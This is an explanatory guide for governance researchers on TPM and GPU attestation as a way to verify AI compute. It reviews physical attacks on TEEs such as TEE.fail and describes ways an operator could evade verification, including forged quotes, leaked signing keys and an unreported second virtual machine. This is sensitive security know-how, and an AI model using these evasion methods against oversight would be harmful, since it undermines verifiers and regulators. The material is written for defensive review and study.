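The usual device for a first attestation lab is a trusted platform module (TPM), the small security component that Avellar and Grunewald suggested for storing a chip's location key. A TPM has a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice to a PCR. It can only send in a measurement, usually the hash of a program, and the TPM then calculates

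$$\text{new} = H(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{measurement})$$

Here *H* is a hash function and ∥ means joining the two values end to end. The lab goes like this:

1. When the computer starts, a small first program hashes the firmware, sends the hash to the TPM, and runs the firmware.
2. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, and the boot loader for the operating system. The computer also keeps an event log, a list of all the measurements.
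3. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge.
4. The TPM signs a digest of the registers together with the challenge. This signed message is called a quote.
5. The verifier checks the signature and challenge, then the certificate chain behind the signing key, then the measurements against a list of reference values for approved software.

The first two steps, called measured boot, record what the computer loads but do not block anything. Intel describes the final register values as a unique fingerprint of all the code that ran during boot, and adds that the platform's manufacturer decides whether to record these measurements. A reviewer should therefore ask which parts of the machine the registers cover.

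Suppose a toy version of *H* sets the new value to the last two digits of 3 × old value + measurement, and the register starts at 0. If the firmware's measurement is 17, the boot loader's is 42 and the operating system's is 8, the register goes to 17, then 93, then 87.

Now the owner installs an altered boot loader that measures 55. The register goes to 17, then 6, then 26, and the verifier receives the wrong final value. The altered boot loader can record a false measurement of what it loads next, but it can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before running the boot loader.

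With the toy function, the boot loader could still repair the register by sending an extra measurement of 75, which would move it from 6 to 93. The operating system would then bring it to 87 as usual. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, finding a measurement that does this would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts.

Nothing measures the first program before it runs, so it is a root of trust, along with the TPM. An owner who can replace that program can make it report 17 regardless of which firmware it loads.

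### Certificates and reference values

A valid signature is useful only if the verifier knows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. Each TPM has a unique endorsement key, which Intel says verifiers use to establish trust in the TPM. A separate attestation key signs quotes. Chiang explains that some TPM manufacturers sign a certificate for the endorsement key and store it in the TPM.

The verifier follows the certificate's signatures up to a manufacturer's key that it already trusts. It then encrypts a random secret that the TPM can recover only if it holds both the endorsement key and the named attestation key. Getting the correct secret back shows that both keys are in the same TPM. The owner also can't write a false quote and have the TPM sign it, because the attestation key can't sign outside data made to look like a quote.

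All of this identifies the TPM rather than the computer around it, so an owner could pass the challenge to a second, uncompromised computer and return that computer's quote. Chiang says that device manufacturers occasionally issue a platform certificate, which links the TPM to details of the device such as its serial number. That narrows the problem, but the verifier still needs to know that the TPM is attached to the machine in question.

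The last check uses the event log. In *go tpm remote attestation*, a worked example by the programmer salrashid123, the verifier replays the log by recalculating the register values from the listed measurements, then confirms that they match the signed values. The verifier can therefore detect an owner's edits to the log, even though the log itself is unsigned.

The log also keeps the reference list short. If a computer loads five programs in turn and each has four approved versions, there are 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, acceptable final values. A verifier with the log needs only 20 reference hashes and can see which program failed the check.

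The following table shows what happens when something goes wrong:

| Situation | Signature and challenge | Certificate chain | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner resends an old quote | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Owner alters the boot loader | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Reference list has the wrong hash for an approved program | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Reference list approves a harmful program | Passes | Passes | Passes |
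| Attacker has the manufacturer's signing key | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Suppose someone enters 43 instead of 42 as the boot loader's reference value. The uncompromised computer still produces 87, its signature is valid and its certificate is genuine, but the verifier rejects it at the last check. The same failure can easily follow an update if the new software is legitimate but the list of reference values is out of date. A regulator who sees a failed check therefore can't conclude that the owner cheated. Including a harmful program's hash in the list is a worse error, because the check then passes when that program runs.

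If the manufacturer's signing key leaks, the attacker can write a program that imitates a TPM, create an endorsement key for it, and sign that key's certificate with the leaked key. The program can then sign any register values the attacker chooses, and the attacker can supply a matching log. The certificate check should catch the imitation, but it passes because the signature on the certificate is valid. The verifier could stop trusting the manufacturer's key, but it would then reject every genuine TPM whose certificate depends on that key, unless it had already recorded those TPMs individually.

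The registers can also control access to data, which is called sealing. In Intel's code sample, the TPM releases a secret key only if the registers match values that an administrator has approved. After an update, the administrator can sign new values. An AI company could use sealing to make a model's weights readable only on approved software, but whoever holds the administrator's signing key could approve any software.

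### Doing the lab at home

Free materials cover the topics of the AI Security Forum's attestation day fairly well. Nokia's *TPMCourse* (2022) teaches the main TPM functions through examples and optional exercises with command-line tools on Linux, and a learner can use it without an instructor. A tutorial from tpm2-software (2020) shows how to build a minimal attestation system with the same tools.

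*Trusted Platform Module*, by the learner belanasaikiran, contains answers to the Nokia exercises. In one, belanasaikiran resets register 23, extends it with a file's hash, and produces a quote. The file's hash ends in 0399, but the register's value ends in 4881 because the TPM hashes the register's old contents together with the file's hash.

The exercise uses register 23 because ordinary software can reset it. The registers that record the boot process return to their starting values only when the machine restarts. If a vendor's scheme relied on a register like 23, an owner could run any software, reset the register, and enter the approved measurements by hand, and the checks of the signature, certificate and reference values would all pass.

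A learner can use a software TPM instead of a physical one, because it runs the same commands. johnforfar's *xnode-tpm-attest* says that such an emulator can test whether quotes have correct signatures and whether secrets stay sealed under the wrong policy. It can't test whether a chip is genuine, because the emulator's certificate chains to a self-signed authority instead of a manufacturer. It also records no real boot measurements, and the registers stay at zero until the learner extends them.

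As an experiment, the learner can add the self-signed authority to the verifier's list of trusted manufacturers. The verifier then accepts quotes from a TPM that doesn't physically exist. An attacker with a leaked manufacturer's key could get such quotes accepted too.

### What GPU confidential computing adds

A TPM quote describes how the host computer started. It usually doesn't cover the firmware inside an accelerator, and it doesn't stop the computer's operator from reading a customer's data in memory. The AI Security Forum covers the second problem on its third day, describing it as the theft of model weights from GPU memory.

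The H100 was Nvidia's first GPU with a confidential mode. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE whose memory the host's processor encrypts. The GPU has its own identity key and signs a report on its firmware and settings. Software in the virtual machine checks that report, agrees on encryption keys with the GPU, and encrypts the data passing between them. The GPU also blocks the host from reading its protected memory. The customer can withhold the key that decrypts the model's weights until these checks succeed.

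The verifier must now check two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU, each with its own manufacturer and reference values. It also needs evidence that both reports come from the same computer. Otherwise, an owner could combine a genuine report from one computer's processor with a genuine report from another computer's GPU.

Attestation mainly helps a compute meter by letting the verifier learn which program wrote the total, which an ordinary security module's signature doesn't show. If the counting program runs in a TEE and the processor's report includes the program's hash, the verifier can compare it with the hash of the version it reviewed, though a matching program may still have a bug. The GPU's report identifies firmware, so it doesn't by itself show whether the chip was training a model or answering users' questions.

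Confidential computing can also make inspection harder. A cloud company that can't read its customers' data can't tell a regulator much about what those customers are training. Tee and Happel's warning about physical attacks still applies if the regulator suspects the hardware's owner.

MATS's *Lucid Computing* page shows how much of this is still research. MATS is a ten-week research fellowship, and Lucid Computing, a company that works on verifiable AI hardware, mentors some of its fellows. Lucid wants confidential-computing clusters to produce evidence of how and where an AI workload ran, so that people can check claims about the workload instead of trusting them. Yet its suggested projects include attacking the trust assumptions behind TEEs and attestation, and finding out what someone with physical access can do. Lucid's business gives it reason to be optimistic, so its interest in these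 questions is a good sign that they remain open.

A software TPM can't replace the hardware in a GPU lab. The learner needs a supported GPU and a processor that can run confidential virtual machines, which some cloud companies rent out together. A beginner could request an attestation report from each, read each field, and note which company's key or reference list it depends on. A rented machine offers no practice with physical attacks, which the cloud company would not allow.

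### What research mentors select for

MATS has a systems-security track, whose main programme for 2026 is scheduled for 28 September to 4 December. Its projects include side channels in data-centre hardware, protocols for verifying how people use AI chips, and designs for highly secure data centres. The track asks for depth in systems or security, plus fluency in at least one area such as cryptography, chips or operating systems. Experience with machine learning is optional. The description emphasises the ability to "reason carefully about adversaries, side channels, and trust boundaries". A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that a verifier relies on from the parts an attacker may control.

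This is close to what this reference calls judgment. An applicant who could only define a TPM would not meet the description, but one who noticed that a quote identifies the TPM and not the computer would be reasoning about a trust boundary. MATS says strong candidates in past cohorts came from company security teams, chip design, cryptography research, government security work, CTFs and embedded systems. Most of these backgrounds take years to acquire. But the list doesn't show which experience produced the skill, and someone who had attended a bootcamp would probably be listed by their job.

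Mentors look for different skills. One, who works on verification with TEEs and zero-knowledge proofs, wants applicants to the security half of the stream to have a security mindset and show that they have tried to break many different systems. Another, who works on how countries could check compliance with AI agreements, asks for analytical and writing skills, research judgment, fast learning and knowledge of the AI landscape. A governance researcher with little laboratory experience might suit the second project much better.

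Mentors also give fellows feedback, which a reading list cannot. In the side-channel stream, they work alongside fellows for two to four hours a week and hold a one-hour weekly check-in, for a total of 30 to 50 hours over ten weeks. They can tell fellows when an experiment is measuring the wrong thing. Mentors in the agreement-verification stream offer about one hour a week, plus detailed comments on plans and drafts.

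### A day or a term

Seven hours of lab work is enough to build a minimal attestation system and break it in a few ways, but not to learn TPMs thoroughly. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, lists an intermediate course on registers, attestation and quotes in *Trusted Computing Education*. Students take an average of 10 hours to complete that course and 8 hours 21 minutes to complete the one before it. A bootcamp participant with no background has to learn the useful parts of both in a day.

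University courses allow much more time. The University of Jyväskylä's *Introduction to Trusted and Confidential Computing* is worth 5 credits, or roughly 135 hours at the usual Finnish rate. Students set up remote attestation and examine their own laptops or other devices. They also study tools such as IMA, which records measurements of files after Linux has started. This matters because boot measurements won't change if an attacker takes over a program after startup.

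MIT students have about 126 hours outside class over the term, or at most 16 hours for each of the eight labs, which is more than twice a bootcamp day. The extra time probably matters most for side channels, where a learner may need several attempts to separate a signal from noise. A pair could finish the website-fingerprinting lab in a day, including the part without memory reads, but would be less likely to finish the cache-attack lab, which MIT rates as hard.

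Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues (2025) ran a training programme in AI security and privacy twice, first as 12 workshops over about six months and then as six workshops over two months. Comparing the two runs can't isolate the effect of length, because the teachers had more practice the second time and the shorter version presumably left things out. A study that taught the same material at two speeds would help.

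For a governance researcher, one day on each of several topics is a reasonable first pass. Researchers learn which component signs what, and can better decide what to study for a term. The bootcamp format also forces people to finish something, while many who start a free course at home will give up at the first installation error. Someone who already wants to assess attestation schemes would do better to spend two weeks on that topic than to follow all ten days of the AI Security Forum's outline.

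Without an instructor, the learner still gets plenty of feedback on whether the code runs. They get much less on whether it checks the right things. A verifier that never compares the challenge will accept every honest quote, so it appears to work. The learner can find such mistakes by giving the verifier evidence that it ought to reject:

- a genuine quote from yesterday, with yesterday's challenge
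- a quote signed by another software TPM's attestation key
- an event log with one changed measurement
- a quote from a TPM whose certificate leads to an unknown authority

The verifier should reject all four, each for the expected reason. Even if it does, the learner can test only for mistakes they have thought of. Someone who doesn't know that software can reset register 23 won't test for that, but an instructor who sees the register in the code can ask what happens when the owner resets it.

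Online groups can replace some of this help. Trusted Computing Group's *New training course to boost global cybersecurity expertise* says students on the intermediate course can join a TPM users' group. Members can probably explain why a command fails. They are less likely to notice that a learner has trusted the wrong component unless the learner posts the whole design, states who the attacker is, and asks them to break it.

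## One verification claim, reviewed with each kind of training

The attestation exercises in a bootcamp end when a verifier accepts good reports and rejects bad ones. Governance researchers would like to go further and have a regulator use reports signed by the hardware to check a company's declaration of which AI models its data centre runs. This section reviews the claim that a TEE's attestation lets an outside party confirm which AI workload an untrusted operator ran.

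Gloria Z (2026) makes a case for this approach in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* and spends half the post on its problems. She wrote it as a MIRI fellow, but the views are her own. Companies such as Apple, Google and WhatsApp already run AI in production inside confidential virtual machines, so they can prove to users that nobody at the company can read their data. The user's app checks the attestation before it opens an encrypted channel. An auditor could make the same check without seeing any user's data. If the approved software also had to log every job, the auditor would know that logging was in place.

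Policy readers often see a stronger version of this claim. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report published by FAR.AI, says confidential computing offers "proof that the code running on AI chips has not been tampered with". A Lawfare article about privacy-preserving computation in general says the verifying side "can be certain" that the correct code ran.

### What one attestation covers

An attestation describes one virtual machine at the moment it started. The operator controls the hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines. The operator can therefore start a second machine with a different model and no logging, much as Anderson's truck drivers used a second set of charts. Gloria Z considers this a serious gap in the plan. The two machines are isolated from each other, so the first machine's attestations can't reveal the second, even though every attestation the auditor receives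 is genuine.

She gives a rough calculation of how much this matters. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and the operator hides 1% of that capacity. An example treaty drafted by MIRI has a strict threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The hidden work reaches it in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.01 \times 10^{4} \times 10^{15}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

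If the GPUs reach only 40% of that speed in practice, it takes about 290 days. An auditor who could account for 99% of the chips' work would still miss a violation completed within a year.

The signed measurement can also leave out something important. Trail of Bits, a security firm, heavily emphasized this problem in its audit of WhatsApp's design. If the measurement doesn't include a launch option that turns off logging, the operator can turn off logging without changing the report. The auditor also needs to confirm that the published source code produces the program named in the report.

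The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that someone with a key certified by the manufacturer signed a report that one virtual machine had started with this software.

### The assumption that failed in 2025

Even the narrower statement is informative only if nobody outside the TEE can read the signing keys. In autumn 2025, two academic groups published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on that assumption. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard.

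The weakness was in how servers encrypt memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail is that identical data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, as long as the key stays the same. This is called deterministic encryption, and cryptography textbooks warn against it early on. In the standard game for encryption, an attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, and has to say which it was. They may also ask for encryptions of any messages they like. A secure scheme keeps them close to guessing:

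$$\Pr[\text{attacker wins}] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

With deterministic encryption, the attacker asks for the encryption of the first message and checks whether it matches the ciphertext they were given, so they win every time. In a server, the attacker can compare only ciphertexts of data stored at the same address, but that was enough to expose keys.

An earlier Intel design for PCs varied the encryption with every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that the move to deterministic encryption was meant to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has told them that a microcode update, the usual way to repair a processor after sale, can't change the memory encryption. *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix for this weakness.

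Of the three attacks, TEE.fail matters most for AI. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) state in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that Nvidia's confidential computing requires a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, two kinds of TEE. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key from a fully updated machine. With it, they could run GPU work outside any TEE and still pass Nvidia's attestation, or present another computer's GPU report as their own. They didn't need a key from the GPU, so a reviewer who asked only how well the GPU protects its keys would have missed this weakness.

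### Who could afford it

KU Leuven reports that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham built the Battering RAM device for less than €50. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* puts the cost of WireTap's equipment at roughly $1,000, and Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. None of these figures includes the researchers' time, but someone repeating published work needs less of it.

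How much the lower price matters depends on the attacker. A government or a large AI developer could easily have paid $170,000, so the assumption was already weak for a treaty. A small cloud company might not have been able to afford that, but it can afford $1,000.

A smuggler needs a new key for every chip to fool the location check, but one key extracted with TEE.fail can sign false reports for any computer, unless the auditor keeps a register of which key belongs to which server. Even with a register, an operator hiding 100 GPUs, at eight to a server, would need keys from only 13 servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs, gives about 15 minutes for the attack, so extracting all 13 keys would take a little over three hours, not counting preparation.

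### What the vendors promised

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption does not protect against such attacks, citing its own 2021 paper. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) takes the same view of the Leuven group's work, as does its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) of TEE.fail. AMD planned no mitigations for either.

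A vendor that calls an attack "out of scope" doesn't promise to defend against it, but may still be able to fix it. For example, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for another attack that requires physical access and that AMD places outside its threat model.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rob Stubbs, a commenter on the post, answers that the main benefits of enclaves are protection from malicious software on the same machine and evidence of what code is running. Stubbs describes fairly well what processor makers sell, but many buyers believe they have bought protection against physical access. NVIDIA encourages that belief in *Confidential AI Solutions* by promising protection regardless of where the platform is.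 A reviewer should check the processor maker's threat model for exclusions, which a product page is unlikely to mention.

For an ordinary cloud customer, guards and locked cages prevent many of the physical attacks that the vendors exclude. The Ritual employee argues that an outsider would struggle to bring an interposer into a large cloud company's data centre unnoticed. Researchers at KU Leuven warn that maintenance staff or a government could get access and leave no trace. Under a treaty, guards and cages give the verifier little assurance, because the guards work for the party suspected of cheating.

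Keeping people away from the machine isn't sufficient either. Tom's Hardware describes a flaw that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestation reports through firmware, which AMD already treats as untrusted in its threat model.

### What would change the answer

The most direct test is to ask an independent laboratory to produce a valid report for software that never ran. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail team forged such a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. The claim would be much stronger if a laboratory with a realistic budget tried this on a future server with different memory encryption and failed.

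Another proposed remedy is to prove who holds the machine. Intel has published a scheme in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. This would reassure a customer who trusts Google, for example, but not an unknown host. It would give a regulator very little assurance about an operator it suspects, because the operator would be vouching for itself. The regulator would need a neutral host, or its own inspectors, seals and cameras.

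Neither of these would reveal the second virtual machine, which costs the operator nothing and breaks no encryption. I would therefore rank full reporting as the weakest assumption, weaker even than the one that the academic attacks defeated. Gloria Z also lists full reporting among the problems with no settled design, but her biggest concern is having to trust the few companies that create and certify the keys. She suggests looking for hidden work by comparing declared jobs with power use and network traffic, among other ways. An auditor could also send a GPU a query that it can answer quickly only if the declared model is already in its memory.

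*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid relying on attested chips. Devices on every cable into the cluster would record hashes of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind a hash. The auditor would have to be sure that every cable has a device.

### Seven reviewers in the summer of 2025

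Suppose seven researchers had each followed only one of the seven routes, then reviewed the claim just before the attacks became public. The findings described here are guesses based on what each route teaches.

The researcher who had read the governance lists would probably have named the right attacker, a state that owns the building, and asked about undeclared chips. But she would have had to take the TEE's strength on trust, and she could also have rejected the claim for no good reason. Gloria Z imagines someone who repeats "SGX is broken; you can't trust Intel" while wondering what SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE, stands for. This person has picked up the vocabulary and may be right, but couldn't defend the conclusion or notice if a new product fixed the problem.

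A reader of Anderson's book would have had the best chance of finding the second virtual machine, because of the book's example of the truck drivers. The example of IBM's certified device would also have led him to ask what the vendor's assurance leaves out, and the answer was in Intel's 2021 paper. But he would not have learned from the book how servers encrypt memory.

The person with a cryptography textbook would have looked beyond the signature, which was sound, and objected as soon as she read that the encryption was deterministic. A less careful student could have shown correctly that nobody can forge a signature without the key, and approved the scheme. Neither would have known what it costs to reach the memory wires.

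A student of MIT's course would have known that a processor's main memory sits on separate chips, and that approved software can leak secrets through shared hardware. He would have been well placed to question why AMD's *TDXRay* also places known side channels outside the company's threat model. But his labs didn't include attacks that require opening the computer's case.

The ChipWhisperer learner would have assumed from the start that someone would open the case. Having seen how much a $60 board can do, she might also have doubted the $170,000 estimate. But she could easily have focused on the GPU's power use and overlooked the memory of the processor beside it. Her labs would not have led her to ask about undeclared work.

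The CTF player would have kept trying odd combinations, such as pairing one computer's processor report with another's GPU report. But competition rules tell players what they may attack, so someone used to them might read "physical attacks are out of scope" and move on, even though an operator has no reason to stay within a vendor's scope.

The bootcamp participant would have understood the reports best. He would have checked that both came from the same computer and asked which settings the measurement covered. On a rented cloud machine, all his checks would have passed, and nothing would have prompted him to consider what the machine's owner could do.

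### Hours, cost and correction

The table's last column refers to the four questions by number: (1) evidence, (2) assumptions, (3) attacker and cost, (4) test. Its entries are judgments based on each route's content, because no study has tested learners on these questions. "Est." marks a rough estimate.

| Route | Hours | Equipment cost | Source of correction | Questions trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
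| Governance reading lists | About 24 | None | None, unless a colleague comments | 2, part of 3 |
| *Security Engineering*, nine chapters | About 11 | None | What happened in each case | 2, part of 3 |
| Cryptography books and exercises | 50 (est.) | None beyond a $60 book | Whether the learner's attack works | 1, 2, part of 4 |
| MIT hardware course | 170, or 60 for the laptop labs (est.) | None for the laptop labs | The learner's own measurements | 1, 4 |
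| ChipWhisperer, SCA101 | 20 (est.) | None with recorded traces, $60–1,115 with a board | The known key | 3, 4 |
| CTF practice | 20–40 (est.) | None | The flag, or a published list of flaws | Part of 3 |
| Bootcamp labs on days 2 to 4 | 21 | None with a software TPM, $20–100 to rent a GPU (est.) | Teaching assistants, or bad reports the learner writes | 1, 2 |

### Does a reviewer need to have broken something?

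Many security specialists doubt that reading is enough. Schneier has long argued that security people habitually ask how a system could fail, and that this habit is harder to teach than technical knowledge. lc (2023), in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, praises the rule in the title, which roughly means "proof of concept or get out". A hacker gets no credit for a flaw until they demonstrate it, however convincing their argument. The rule discourages people who are good at sounding clever about weaknesses that don't exist.

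In a reply to lc, one commenter pointed out a drawback of this rule. A list of worked-out attacks will leave out some real threats, although a list of all possible threats will include some that aren't real. A regulator who counted every suspicion would never approve anything, but if they had accepted only demonstrated attacks, they would have relied on server TEEs until autumn 2025.

Breaking systems may also train only part of the skill. LessWrong's *Security Mindset* page describes a good security argument as one that rests on as few assumptions as possible, each very certain, and guarantees something useful. It adds that building such an argument takes a different mindset from finding holes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 post *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, which the page lists, similarly distinguishes defending against the attacks one can imagine from designing a system that depends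 on very little. A reviewer of verification claims needs to count assumptions, and can practise that without working on hardware.

The opposing view is that a policy researcher needs only enough knowledge to question specialists. Cankaya works somewhat like this in the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, making definite proposals, asking questions of experts in particular fields, and inviting them to point out errors. This works well if the right experts answer and the researcher can tell a good answer from a bad one. If an official asks whether the keys are safe, a vendor may accurately reply "yes, within our threat model", but the official still has to know to ask what that model excludes.

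The history of the TEE attacks partly supports each side. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone with physical access could learn secrets by watching traffic to memory. Intel published its exclusion in 2021. In June 2024, the Ritual employee wrote that a TEE could be running in someone's lab and that direct attestation would not reveal this. A careful reader could therefore have found the weak assumption before anyone built the 2025 devices.

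But reading gave the wrong estimate of what a physical attack costs. Chuang and colleagues report that companies using TEEs often dismissed physical attacks as possible only in controlled laboratories with expensive equipment. The demonstration showed that this was wrong, and some of these companies then began to check where their machines were.

There is no direct evidence on whether skill at breaking systems transfers to judging unfamiliar ones, and the CTF studies did not test this. Experience can mislead, as it did the MITRE competitors who trusted a memory protection that did nothing on their chip. Nobody seems to have tested the other view either, that a little training helps policy researchers ask specialists better questions.

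On this evidence, a governance researcher can learn to answer questions 1 and 2 mostly by reading and writing. Question 3 requires experience of trying the attack, but the researcher can consult a specialist who has it. It still seems worth the researcher completing one attack, because people who have done so know how much of a quoted cost is equipment, how much is skill, and which part falls once somebody publishes the method.

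### Writing an objection memo

Published proposals are convenient for practice because many include a discussion of their own weaknesses. The learner reads a proposal up to that discussion, writes a one-page memo answering the four questions, and then compares the memo with the discussion.

Gloria Z's post suits this well if the learner doesn't already know its argument. The first half explains why TEEs are attractive and ends with the question of whether the problem is solved. The learner can stop there, just before "TEE Gotchas", and spend an hour on the memo. The memo should name the single weakest assumption, because an unranked list of 20 worries doesn't help an official decide anything. It should also give a cost, even a guess such as "between $500 and $50,000", so the learner can later check how accurate it was.

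The comparison sorts objections into those both people found, those only the author found, and those only the learner found. The objections only the author found show what to study next. Those only the learner found may be real discoveries or misunderstandings, so it is worth showing them to someone who knows the subject. An AI model can check them too, but only after the learner finishes the memo.

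The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much both people missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by tagging some and seeing how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. If the learner finds *a* valid objections, the author finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{a\,b}{m}$$

If the learner found 6 objections, the author found 10 and 3 of them are the same, the estimated total is 20. Together they found 13, so about 7 remain. The method assumes that all objections are equally easy to find and that the two people searched independently. But both will notice the obvious ones, so the true number is probably higher.

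One commenter on Gloria Z's post rejects TEEs because companies have used them for decades to restrict what users can do with their own devices. This may be a good reason to oppose a policy, but it isn't evidence that an attestation is false, so a memo should keep the two kinds of objection separate.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team published two more suitable posts in 2026:

- *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (29 May) surveys possible leaks and defences that could be added to existing buildings. The learner can list the ways information might leave a data centre, then see which ones the survey adds.
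- *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (30 July) investigates a way to verify that chips aren't training a model. The interconnect is the set of links between chips, and large training runs usually send a lot of data over it. An obvious objection to try is that an operator might train with less communication.

Cankaya's working paper is a harder exercise. The learner should cover up its questions to experts on a first reading, because those questions mark many of the places where the author is unsure.

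### Forty hours or two hundred

The following two plans are untested estimates and assume that the learner can program a little. Someone who can't should spend the laboratory hours on more memos and the paper version of the forgery game.

| Work | 40-hour plan | 200-hour plan |
|---|---|---|
| Governance reading | 5: the RAND paper and the O'Gara survey | 24: MIRI's lists as well |
| *Security Engineering* | 4: chapters 14 and 18 | 11: all nine chapters |
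| Cryptography books | 11: Aumasson | 19: plus Boneh and Shoup on signatures and identification |
| Cryptopals | None | 30: sets 1 and 6, with the earlier exercises they need |
| Attestation with a software TPM | 7 | 25: plus reports from a rented GPU |
| ChipWhisperer | 6: first attacks on recorded traces | 25: SCA101 and some voltage faults on a Nano |
| MIT's website-fingerprinting lab | None | 30: with both research papers and extra controls |
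| Searching for flaws | None | 12: an old Hack@DAC design, or Microcorruption |
| Objection memos | 7: two memos | 24: eight memos |

The shorter plan takes one full-time week and costs about $60 for Aumasson's book. It suits someone who will commission or read security reviews. The longer plan takes 20 weeks at ten hours a week and costs perhaps $140 to $220 for the book, a Nano and some GPU rental. It is for someone who expects to publish assessments of verification claims.

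In both plans, the learner should write the first memo before any other study and the last one at the end, on a proposal of similar difficulty. The learner can then remove the dates, give both memos to a specialist, and ask which one describes the more serious problem.
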